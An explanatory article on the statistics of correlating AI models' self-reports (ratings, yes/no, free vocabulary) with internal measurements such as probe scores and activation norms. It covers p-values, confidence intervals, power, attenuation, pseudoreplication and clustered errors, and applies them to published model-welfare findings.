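# Statistical inference from correlations between AI self-reports and internal measurements

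## Self-reports, internal measurements and the correlation between them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If someone asks a model how it feels, it will usually answer. To find out whether these answers are related to the network's workings, researchers often collect many of them, measure something inside the model at about the same moment each time, and calculate how closely the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The result is a correlation coefficient, usually reported with a p-value.

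A *self-report* is a model's description of its own state, given as a number, a yes or no, or free text. An *internal measurement* is a quantity that researchers compute from the model's activations or output probabilities rather than from the text it generates. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes at each layer while it processes text.

### Why anyone compares the two

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already uses self-reports in its model welfare assessments. These assessments examine whether a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally and, if so, how things are going for it. Anthropic first included one in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes around 40 automated interviews on each of 41 questions about the model's circumstances. When a question touched on something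 potentially negative, the interviewer asked for a rating from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The ratings averaged 4.51, slightly above the neutral 4. The next model, Mythos 5.1, averaged 4.41 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September.

Monitoring is another proposed use. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, points out that reading a state from activations requires access to the model's weights and separate preparation for each model and concept. A rating requires only a question, so it would also work on a proprietary system whose weights outsiders can't access.

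Training can produce fluent self-reports with no corresponding state behind them. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023), an early proposal for the field, starts from this problem. A model learns from human writing, in which people constantly describe their pains and desires, so "I am in pain" is a likely continuation of some texts whether or not anything in the model resembles pain. Later training on human preferences may then reward or punish particular statements about inner states. Perez and Long therefore gave the self-reports of the models of their day no weight as evidence. They proposed training models on questions about themselves with known answers, hoping that accuracy would carry over to questions without known answers. They also proposed using internal measurements to corroborate the results, but they weren't confident that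 the overall approach would work.

Denials and doubts have the same problem. In 93.9% of its interview responses, Mythos 5.1 included the caveat that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic doubts that this caveat comes from advanced self-awareness and suggests that the training data may contain discussions of this worry. More text from the model won't resolve the question, which is the main reason to measure its internals. But *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on an earlier Claude model, warns that a developer who relies on self-reports and internal emotion representations may end up optimizing both instead of welfare.

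### The forms a self-report takes

Numeric ratings are the easiest self-reports to correlate with other measurements. Martorell had small open models talk with a simulated user about everyday topics such as meal planning, then added a message asking the model to rate its current happiness from 0 to 9. Martorell also asked about interest, focus and impulsivity.

Yes-or-no reports suit experiments in which the researcher knows the right answer. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. He injected a concept in only some trials. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, and the production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. The models also added details, such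 as that the thought felt intense. Lindsey treats these details as possible *confabulation*, meaning plausible description that isn't based on any examination of the model's internal state.

In a free-vocabulary self-report, the model chooses its own words and the researcher counts them. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked models for 1,000 numbered observations of their own processing in a single response and invited them to invent terms. Dadfar then grouped the words into families, so that "loop", "recursive", "circular", "iteration" and "cyclical" all counted as loop vocabulary. The count for each family in each run is the self-report used in the statistics.

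### What researchers measure inside

A *probe* is a direction or simple classifier that researchers fit to activations in order to read off one property. To build a probe for happiness, one can record activations while the model produces happy text and while it produces sad text, and look for the direction that separates the two sets. The output of the probe, the *probe score*, tells how far a given activation lies along that direction:

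$$s = \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v} = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots$$

Here **h** is the activation and **v** is the probe direction, scaled to length 1. If activations had only two entries, an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give a score of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Real activations have thousands of entries. Martorell averages the score over several neighbouring layers and over all the tokens of the model's last reply.

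A high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the direction for anything, or that the direction tracks the model's own state. Anthropic cautions that its emotion probes also respond to surface-level meaning and context. For example, a conversation about a funeral may raise a sadness score simply because of its topic.

*Steering* uses the same direction to intervene on the model. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations, so that **h** becomes **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. Lindsey's injected thoughts are an example of steering.

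Other measurements need no probe. The *activation norm* is the length of the whole activation vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, (3, 4) has norm 5. The norm measures only the activation's size, not what the activation represents. Dadfar computes the norm at every token of a run and summarises the series in several ways, including the largest value, the standard deviation (how much the norm fluctuates) and the lag-1 autocorrelation (how closely the norm at one token resembles the norm at the previous token).

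Output probabilities, which the model assigns to each possible next token, can also serve as an internal measurement. A researcher might compare the confidence a model states in an answer with the probability it gave that answer. Martorell cites several studies in which the two differ and stated confidence clusters at high values and multiples of five.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Martorell reads the probe before and after the rating question appears, and finds that the question itself shifts the probe's score. Anthropic reads its emotion probes on the turn in which the model gives its rating, so its correlations concern the model's state after the question.

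### Reading a rating from the digit probabilities

Ratings bunch up just as stated confidence does. If the model always outputs its most probable digit (*greedy decoding*), Martorell finds that nearly every conversation gets one of a few values, and a series that hardly varies can't track anything. His remedy is to take the probability of each digit and compute the expected value:

$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \cdot P(i)$$

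The probabilities are first rescaled so that the ten digits sum to 1. Take two invented conversations:

| Digit | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Greedy rating | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.9 |
| Conversation B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 7 | 6.3 |

For A the sum is 0.50 + 1.20 + 3.15 + 1.60 + 0.45 = 6.9. Greedy decoding gives 7 both times, so a user who saw only the text would miss the difference. The expected value is computed from output probabilities and never appears in the text, but it still counts as a self-report because it summarises the answers that the model would give to the question.

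### Pearson's r and Spearman's rho

Suppose a researcher has a happiness probe score and an expected-value rating for each of six conversations. The figures are invented, and the units of the probe score are arbitrary.

| Conversation | Probe score x | Rating y | x − mean | y − mean | Product | Rank of x | Rank of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | −3 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.0 | −2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
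| 3 | 3 | 5.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 6.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 6 | 6 |

*Pearson's r* measures how well a straight line describes the relation:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The mean probe score is 4 and the mean rating is 6.0. The numerator of r is the sum, over conversations, of the product of the two values' deviations from their means. A product is positive when both values lie on the same side of their means and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Here the products sum to 7.7. The squared deviations sum to 40 for the probe score and 2.18 for the rating, so r = 7.7 / √(40 × 2.18) ≈ 0.82. The denominator keeps r between −1 and 1 whatever the units.

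*Spearman's rho* uses only the order. One replaces every value by its rank and computes Pearson's r on the ranks. If there are no ties, this comes to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where d is the difference between the two ranks of a conversation and n is the number of conversations. Conversations 2 to 5 each have ranks one apart, so the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89.

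Extreme values can change r without changing rho. If the sixth probe score were 19 instead of 9, r would drop to about 0.71, because the points would no longer lie near a line, while rho would stay the same. An extreme point can also raise r. In 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B, Dadfar found r = 0.44 between the count of loop words and the autocorrelation of the activation norm. After he removed outliers, r was 0.38, and rho on the runs was 0.36. Rho is the natural choice for ratings and probe scores, since nobody knows whether the step from 6 to 7 on a model's scale equals the step from 7 to 8.

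### What a p-value is

Across six conversations, probe scores and ratings could be correlated by chance. We can judge how easily this could happen by starting from a *null hypothesis*, here that probe score and rating are not associated. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold.

With six conversations, one can find p by counting. There are 720 ways to match six rating ranks to six probe ranks. If the null hypothesis is true and the conversations are independent of one another, all 720 are equally likely. Twelve of them give a rho at least as high as the one in the table, and another twelve give one at least as far below zero. Counting both signs, p = 24/720 ≈ 0.033. Researchers usually choose a *significance level* in advance, most often 0.05, and call the result statistically significant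 if p falls below it. For larger samples, software calculates p with a formula or a random selection of re-pairings.

The calculation of p assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so p can't be the probability that it is true, although people very often read it that way. For example, p = 0.033 doesn't mean a 96.7% chance of a real association. That chance also depends on what share of the associations researchers test are real. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs of self-reports and internal measurements are truly associated, and that a test detects half of the real associations. At a significance level of 0.05, the test will flag 50 real associations and, on average, 45 of the 900 unassociated pairs, so almost half of the significant results will be false.

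The other common misreading treats a p-value above 0.05 as proof of no association. Dadfar also had the model write 25 texts about roller coasters, knitting and other outside subjects, and in these the correlation between loop words and autocorrelation was 0.05, with p = 0.82. He concludes that the correspondence "vanishes entirely" outside self-examination. The estimate is close to zero, but with only 25 texts it is imprecise, and a moderate true correlation could easily have produced it.

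### Four claims that one coefficient is made to carry

A sentence such as "the model's ratings track its internal state (r = 0.44, p = 0.002)" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

1. **The two quantities are associated.** In conversations like those in the sample, knowing one quantity helps to predict the other. The coefficient and its p-value bear directly on this claim, provided that the assumptions of the test hold.

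2. **The association is positive.** This concerns the sign, and which sign makes sense depends on what the probe reads. In the Mythos 5 interviews, Anthropic found a rho of 0.40 between self-rated sentiment and the probe for "refreshed", and −0.37 for "exasperated". Both fit the idea that better ratings go with better states. Researchers who predict the sign beforehand sometimes use a one-tailed test, which counts only results of that sign as evidence.

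3. **The state causes the report.** Neither r nor rho can show this, since both come out the same when x and y swap places. A cheerful conversation might raise the happiness score and, separately, make a high rating the likely next token, as it would for anyone rating the transcript. In Dadfar's runs the word "pull", which the prompt itself supplies, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, nearly as strongly as the loop words. Steering is better evidence here: if a researcher shifts the state and the rating moves with it, the state has at least some influence on the rating. People call both this claim and the claim about sign "directional", and a one-tailed test helps only with the sign.

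4. **The model knows its state.** Causation isn't enough for this either. A steered model may write a few gloomy sentences, and the rating may then follow from those sentences, as it would for any reader. Lindsey therefore requires that a report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state, and that this influence not pass through the model's own earlier output. He adds a requirement that is harder to test, that the model register the state internally before putting it into words. If steering towards "love" makes a model complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the steering may only have made that word more likely. Asking whether the model notices an unusual thought is a better test, because the injected concept doesn't by itself make "yes" the likelier answer.

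## How strong a correlation is and how precisely it is known

A p-value depends on both the size of a correlation and the number of observations. In the six invented conversations above, r was 0.82, and the usual formula for Pearson's r gives p ≈ 0.04. If another researcher compared probe scores and ratings in 3,600 conversations and found r = 0.05, p would be much smaller, about 0.003, even though the ratings would be almost unrelated to the probe scores. Judging how closely a model's reports follow an internal measurement therefore requires the coefficient itself and its confidence interval.

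### What r squared measures

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. If a researcher uses the best-fitting straight line through the points to predict each rating from its probe score, the predictions account for a share of the variance in the ratings equal to r². For r = 0.44, that share is 0.44² ≈ 0.19, or 19%. Predicting the probe scores from the ratings gives the same share, which is why people call it *shared variance*.

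Knowing the probe score reduces the typical error in predicting the rating by about 10%, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.90. If both quantities follow bell curves, then out of two randomly chosen conversations, the one with the higher probe score also has the higher rating about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated quantities. A correlation of this strength could still be useful for averages over many conversations, but it would not be much use for judging a single one.

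### A confidence interval from Fisher's z

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For many quantities, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors works well, where the *standard error* is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated studies. This works badly for r. Because r can't exceed 1, estimates of a strong positive correlation cluster just below 1, with a longer tail of lower values. The standard error also depends on the unknown true correlation R. It is roughly (1 − R²)/√n, where n is the number of observations.

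The statistician Ronald Fisher solved both problems by stretching the scale. He looked for a quantity z, computed from r, whose standard error is the same wherever R lies. A small change in r changes z by that amount times the slope of z, so the slope has to cancel the factor 1 − R². It must therefore be 1/(1 − r²), and adding up the slope from 0 to r gives

$$z = \int_0^r \frac{du}{1-u^2} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \operatorname{atanh} r, \qquad SE(z) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

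The 3 is a correction for small samples. The formula assumes that the observations are independent and that the two quantities jointly follow something like a bell curve. For r = 0.44 from 50 runs, the steps are:

1. z = ½ ln(1.44 / 0.56) = 0.472.
2. The standard error is 1/√47 = 0.146.
3. The interval for z is 0.472 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or 0.186 to 0.758.
4. The inverse function, tanh, turns these limits back into correlations of 0.18 and 0.64.

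The interval corresponds to shared variance of 3% to 41%. A true correlation at the bottom of that range would be barely useful, while one at the top would be strong for this kind of research. The estimate from the six conversations is much less precise. Its r of 0.82 has an interval from 0.04 to 0.98, so we can conclude only that the correlation is probably positive. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many observations.

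### How many observations a study needs

*Power* is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the true correlation has some stated size. Researchers often aim for 80%. Fisher's z gives the sample size this takes in a two-tailed test at the 5% level:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{atanh} R}\right)^2 + 3$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A one-tailed test would need about a fifth fewer observations. The last two columns below use the same approximation for a study that stops at 50 observations.

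| True correlation | n for 80% power | Chance of significance with n = 50 | Average size of a significant r with n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 47 | 83% | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 28% | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 783 | 11% | 0.34 |

A study of fifty runs will find a correlation of 0.4 most of the time, but will miss a correlation of 0.2 about seven times in ten.

### Why small significant studies exaggerate

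With 50 observations, r has to reach about 0.28 in either direction to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.1, every significant result is at least 2.8 times the true size, and the average one is more than three times the true size. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this a type M error, for magnitude, and calls a significant result with the wrong sign a type S error. In the last row of the table, about 4% of significant results would have the wrong sign.

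The right-hand column rises only from 0.34 to 0.43 while the true correlation quadruples. So readers who see only significant results can learn little from a reported r ≈ 0.4 in 50 runs about whether the true correlation is nearer 0.1 or 0.4. The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, not from the formula for r. If a researcher published every coefficient, significant or not, they would be right on average. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating the likely exaggeration from a plausible true size taken from outside the study, because a noisy study's own estimate may be exaggerated.

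In *At What Sample Size Do Correlations Stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) simulated studies that add participants one at a time and looked for the point after which the running correlation stays close to its true value. They concluded that the sample should approach 250 for the effect sizes typical of psychology. With 50 participants, the estimate is often still unstable.

Brain imaging offers a more discouraging precedent. In *Reproducible Brain-Wide Association Studies Require Thousands of Individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) correlated features of brain scans with cognitive ability and mental health in three datasets totaling about 50,000 people. The median absolute correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. Typical studies in the field had about 25 participants. With that few, a correlation must reach 0.40 to be statistically significant,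 so even the 0.16 correlation would be significant only if a study overstated it about two and a half times.

I see no reason to expect correlations near 0.01 in language models. A probe and a rating come from the same network within the same few tokens, whereas a brain scan and a questionnaire may be days apart. Small samples can exaggerate correlations in the same way in both fields, but a sample of 50 is harder to excuse with language models because running a model another thousand times costs much less than scanning a thousand people.

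### Noise, narrow range and coarse ratings

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation between samples. If the measurements are poor, a huge sample gives a very precise estimate of the wrong correlation.

Random noise in either quantity pulls r towards zero, which statisticians call *attenuation*. The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences and not from noise, and one can estimate it by measuring twice and correlating the results. Noise that has nothing to do with the other quantity leaves the covariance (the average product of deviations, which forms the numerator of r) unchanged on average. It does inflate the standard deviations in the denominator. The result is

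$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}$$

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.35 ≈ 0.35. With the same reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would appear as 0.59. Averaging four repeated measurements raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8, which raises the observed correlation from 0.35 to about 0.45.

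One can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed r by the square root in the formula, but only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which is doubtful here. A stray gloomy sentence might lower both the rating and the happiness score, and shared noise like this raises the observed r.

A self-rating can depend heavily on the interviewer. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5, the average self-rating differed by 0.85 on the 7-point scale between interviewers who led the model in a positive direction and those who led it in a negative one. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic reported a difference of 0.35 in the model's own card but 0.57 in the July card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic describes consistency using a judge model's rating of how similar the positions are across interviews, which was 7.55 out of 10 for Mythos 5, but this rating can't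 be used in the attenuation formula. Anthropic repeats each question dozens of times, so it presumably has the data to calculate a proper reliability coefficient.

A narrow range of cases also weakens r. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 across all of a model's conversations, and a study samples only conversations whose probe scores vary half as much. If the relation is linear with even scatter, r drops to about 0.35. Adding extreme cases strengthens it. When Anthropic studied the task preferences of Claude Mythos Preview, 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks came from clusters of real usage, and the other 430 covered outlying topics, including harmful requests. A correlation across all 3,600 might be quite different from one across the everyday tasks alone.

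Ratings can also have a narrow range. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos Preview, 43.2% of self-ratings were mildly negative, 20.9% neutral and 33.8% mildly positive. Only 2.1% fell outside these three values. If the underlying inclination followed a bell curve and the model rounded it to three values in these proportions, r would keep about 87% of its size, so 0.46 would appear as 0.40. The correlation shrinks much more when nearly all ratings take one value. With 95% of ratings on one value and 5% on the next, r keeps only 47% of its size. Martorell uses expected-value ratings to try to avoid this situation.

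### Outliers and flexible curves

A single odd run can create a correlation. If two quantities are exactly uncorrelated across 49 runs, adding one run that lies five standard deviations above the mean on both gives a Pearson's r of 0.33, with p ≈ 0.02. For example, a run in which the model gets stuck repeating itself could create a correlation between a count of loop words and a measure of repetition in the activations. Such a run would barely change Spearman's rho, so it helps to ask for both coefficients and a plot.

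Flexible curves also make a relationship look stronger than it is, though this is harder to notice. *Isotonic regression* fits the best curve that never goes down. It suits ratings, whose steps may be uneven, because it doesn't require a straight line. Its R² is again the share of variance that the fit accounts for, and Martorell uses it alongside rho. But the curve is flexible enough to fit noise as well, which inflates R².

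For the six invented conversations, a straight line gives r² = 0.68. The ratings in order of probe score are 5.0, 6.0, 5.5, 6.5, 6.2 and 6.8. Isotonic regression keeps the first and last, replaces 6.0 and 5.5 with their average of 5.75, and replaces 6.5 and 6.2 with 6.35. The squared error is then 0.17 out of a total of 2.18, so R² = 0.92. R² is higher because isotonic regression fits the same data more flexibly than a straight line does.

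For pure bell-shaped noise, the average isotonic R² has an exact formula:

$$\text{average } R^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}}{n-1}$$

When two variables are unrelated, a straight line fitted to n observations has an average R² of 1/(n − 1). With six observations, that is 0.20, compared with 0.29 for an isotonic fit. With 50, the averages are 0.02 and 0.07. Taking the square root of an isotonic R² of 0.07 would wrongly suggest a correlation of about 0.27, so a reader needs to know n, and preferably the R² that the same procedure gives on shuffled ratings.

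### Evidence for no association

Dadfar found a correlation of 0.05 across 25 texts about outside subjects. If the texts are independent, Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.35 to 0.44. The upper end matches the correlation he found when the model examined itself.

Fisher's z provides a direct test of whether the two correlations differ. The z values are 0.472 and 0.050, a difference of 0.422. The standard error of the difference is √(1/47 + 1/22) = 0.258, so the difference is 1.63 standard errors, with p ≈ 0.10. The difference is not significant, even though only one of the correlations is.

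Positive evidence that a correlation is negligible requires an *equivalence test*. The researcher first decides which correlations would be too small to matter, say anything between −0.2 and 0.2. The researcher then tests, at the 5% level each, whether the data rule out a true correlation of −0.2 or lower and whether they rule out one of 0.2 or higher. If both tests succeed, the researcher can claim that the correlation is negligible by that standard. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. For Dadfar's 25 texts, the 90% interval is −0.29 to 0.38, which extends past both limits, so both tests fail.

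Equivalence tests need many observations. If the true correlation is exactly zero, an 80% chance of showing that it lies within ±0.2 requires about 210 observations, and showing that it lies within ±0.1 requires about 850. The choice of limits is also a judgement, and a researcher who makes it after seeing the confidence interval can make almost any result pass.

The same reasoning applies to differences between averages. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that positively framed questions raised probed sadness slightly, by 0.0105, while the model read them. The effect didn't persist into the answers, where the difference was −0.001 and not significant. An estimate that close to zero suggests that the effect faded, but to claim that nothing persisted, one would also want an interval that excludes 0.0105.

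### The correlations in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview lists among its key findings that the model's self-reports "tend to correlate well" with its behaviour and its internal representations of emotion concepts. One of the analyses behind this finding used 450 questions about the model's circumstances. The model answered in free text, a judge model scored the emotion expressed in each answer, and Anthropic correlated those scores with the readings of emotion probes.

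Across seven dimensions, r ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence (how positive or negative an emotion is). Anthropic's text gives no confidence intervals. If the 450 answers are independent, Fisher's formula gives 95% intervals of 0.09 to 0.27 for calm and 0.38 to 0.53 for valence. Both intervals are clearly above zero, but the shared variance ranges from 3% to 21%, and the word "well" seems generous for the weakest correlations.

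In the other analysis, Anthropic offered models pairs of tasks, turned their choices into a preference score for each task, and correlated the scores with probe readings taken just before the response. Preference correlated with arousal, the intensity of an emotion, at 0.35 to 0.43 in all four models tested. Its correlation with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. With 3,600 tasks, a correlation beyond about ±0.03 is statistically significant if the tasks are independent, so sampling error probably doesn't explain why the sign differs between models. Anthropic counts the correlation between preferences and valence as one of several signs that Mythos Preview's self-reports are slightly more reliable than those of earlier models, but its text gives only the range across the four models.

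In its May card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic compares three measures: emotion probes, a judge's score for the emotion in the answers, and self-rated sentiment. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is slightly less positive than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on all three. It gives no coefficient between self-ratings and probes in this comparison, and one coefficient across so few models would mean little. The text gives judged scores for four models, and four items have 24 possible orders, so even perfect agreement between two rankings has a two-tailed p of 2/24 ≈ 0.083.

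In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic correlated the model's own numeric ratings with 57 emotion probes. The correlations of 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated" were among the strongest. A rho of 0.40 means the two sets of ranks share 16% of their variance.

The text doesn't state how many ratings went into these coefficients. It gives no confidence interval and no p-value. About 40 interviews on each of 41 questions would make roughly 1,640 transcripts, but not every question called for a rating, so the true number is probably lower. Treating rho like r, which makes the intervals slightly too narrow, one can calculate two extremes for the 0.40:

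- If there were 1,640 independent ratings, the 95% interval would be 0.36 to 0.44.
- If repeated interviews on one question added no information, leaving 41 observations, it would be 0.11 to 0.63.

Which is closer to the truth depends on how much interviews on the same question resemble each other, and the card doesn't give the figures needed to tell.

The two headline coefficients also come from a list of the emotions *most* correlated with self-ratings. Picking the largest of 57 estimates exaggerates the correlation, just as picking the significant ones does. The exaggeration would be small with 1,640 independent ratings, since the standard error would be only 0.025, but it could be large with 41 observations. If every true correlation were zero and the 57 probes were independent, the largest estimate would still typically reach about 0.39. The probes surely aren't independent, since they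 include "happy", "joyful" and "cheerful", but even among ten independent probes the largest estimate would typically reach about 0.29.

I doubt that chance explains the whole pattern. Anthropic found that the ratings correlated positively with positive emotions and negatively with negative ones, with similar magnitudes in the other models it queried. These results are only partly independent, because the probes overlap and the models were given the same questions. Still, the association seems most likely to be real but modest.

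Anthropic also reviewed the transcripts in which ratings and probes diverged most. It found no clear trends and no cases in which the model seemed to suppress an internal state, but said it would need to better understand how these representations relate to self-reports before it could be confident of this. The correlation leaves 84% of the variance in ranks unexplained, and much of the disagreement could have causes other than suppression, including noise in the probes, coarse ratings and the interviewer's influence.

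Later cards don't make the estimate more precise. Anthropic repeated the interviews, about 25 per question, for Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September, but neither card's welfare chapter has a section comparing self-ratings with emotion probes. The September ratings would be of limited use for such a comparison anyway, because Anthropic describes their overall variance as low. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic agrees with its models that a better understanding of self-reports would significantly improve its welfare evaluations, and notes that methods based on model internals have their own uncertainties.

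## What counts as one independent observation

The number of independent ratings in the Mythos 5 interviews could be anywhere from 41 to about 1,640, and the number is similarly uncertain in most studies of self-reports. A researcher can run a language model many times, and each run yields another self-report paired with an internal measurement, but these pairs may not be independent. Two turns of one conversation share a topic and a user, two answers to one prompt share the whole prompt, and two models from one family share much of their training. A pair that largely repeats an earlier one adds little information, yet the usual formulas for p-values and confidence intervals treat every pair as independent.

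### Pseudoreplication

The name for this mistake, pseudoreplication, comes from ecology. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates in 1 metre and 10 metres of water. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags can show that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. The study therefore has only one observation per depth for a claim about depth, however many bags it uses.

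*Pseudoreplication* is testing for an effect as if the samples were independent replicates when they aren't. Hurlbert found it in 27% of 176 field experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

*Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (Hurlbert, 1993), a later commentary, lists simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication. Researchers studying language models can make all three errors. Simple pseudoreplication occurs when they sample one cheerful prompt and one gloomy prompt fifty times each, then draw a conclusion about cheerful and gloomy prompts in general. Temporal pseudoreplication occurs when they treat ten successive turns of one conversation as ten replicates. Sacrificial pseudoreplication occurs when they have genuine replicates, say 40 conversations, but pool the turns into 400 points without keeping track of which conversation each came from.

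Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that concern about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of randomization, independence and statistical inference. This objection seems stronger for experiments with randomly assigned treatments than for correlations between ratings and probe scores, because ratings are not randomly assigned to turns and researchers can calculate how much the dependence between turns adds to the error in r.

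### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The calculation needs a measure of how similar the turns of one conversation are. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of a quantity's variance that lies between groups:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between conversations}}{\text{variance between} + \text{variance within conversations}}$$

The ICC also equals the correlation between the values of two turns picked at random from the same conversation. An ICC of 0 means that turns from the same conversation are no more alike than turns from different conversations, and an ICC of 1 means that every turn in a conversation has the same value.

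Suppose that x and y are a probe score and a rating, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and that they are unrelated. With n points in total, r is roughly the average of the products xy. The variance of the sum of these products has a contribution of 1 from each point. Two different turns of the same conversation add a further ICC of x times ICC of y, because both their probe scores and their ratings are alike. Turns of different conversations add nothing. If every conversation has m turns, each point has m − 1 such partners, so

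$$\text{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left[1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}_x \times \text{ICC}_y\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent points that would estimate r equally well.

With 40 conversations of ten turns each and both ICCs at 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.49 = 5.41, so the 400 points carry as much information as about 74 independent ones. The coefficient needed for significance at the 5% level rises from about 0.10 to 0.23. If there were no correlation, a researcher who used the threshold for 400 independent points would find a significant one about 40% of the time.

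The table applies the formula to this case and to the Mythos 5 interviews, assuming 40 usable ratings on each of 41 questions. The ICCs are illustrative.

| ICC of both quantities | Effective n, 40 conversations × 10 turns | Effective n, 41 questions × 40 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1,640 |
| 0.3 | 221 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 123 | 153 |
| 0.7 | 74 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 50 |
| 1 | 40 | 41 |

At an ICC of 0.7, the interviews provide only slightly more information than the conversations, despite having four times as many data points. Adding questions would help a lot, but adding interviews on the same question would help very little.

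The problem arises only when both the ratings and the probe scores are clustered. If the ratings varied at random from turn to turn, the design effect would be 1 no matter how similar the probe scores were.

The formula assumes that the conversations are equally long, independent of one another and free of any shared trend, and that there are enough of them for the approximation to hold. Because it describes the variance of r when the true correlation is zero, it gives only a rough guide to the confidence interval around a strong correlation. It also assumes that turns 1 and 10 are as strongly correlated as turns 1 and 2, which is often wrong. In the current version of Martorell's study, which covers eight models, probe scores at the start of consecutive replies correlate at 0.41 to 0.58 on average, depending on the concept. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring turns is 0.5 for both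 probe scores and ratings. If it stays at 0.5 however far apart the turns are, 400 points are equivalent to about 123 independent observations. If it halves with each further turn, the 400 points are equivalent to about 250.

### Asking the same question again

Researchers who test models' abilities face the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set. Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller therefore recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists developed for grouped data. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance of the average score and adds a term based on the product of the deviations from that average for each pair of scores from the same passage.

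Accounting for dependence between questions raised the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. The required sample grows with the square of that factor, so the questions gave about as much precision as one-ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. Because the factor varies this much, researchers can't apply a standard correction and have to estimate the dependence in their own data.

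Miller also works out what repeated answers can achieve. If a test has n questions and the model answers each K times, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

Here V<sub>questions</sub> is the variance between questions and V<sub>answers</sub> is the average variance between answers to the same question. Repeating each question shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and unlimited repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds. Treating all the answers as independent would make the variance appear to fall toward zero as answers are added.

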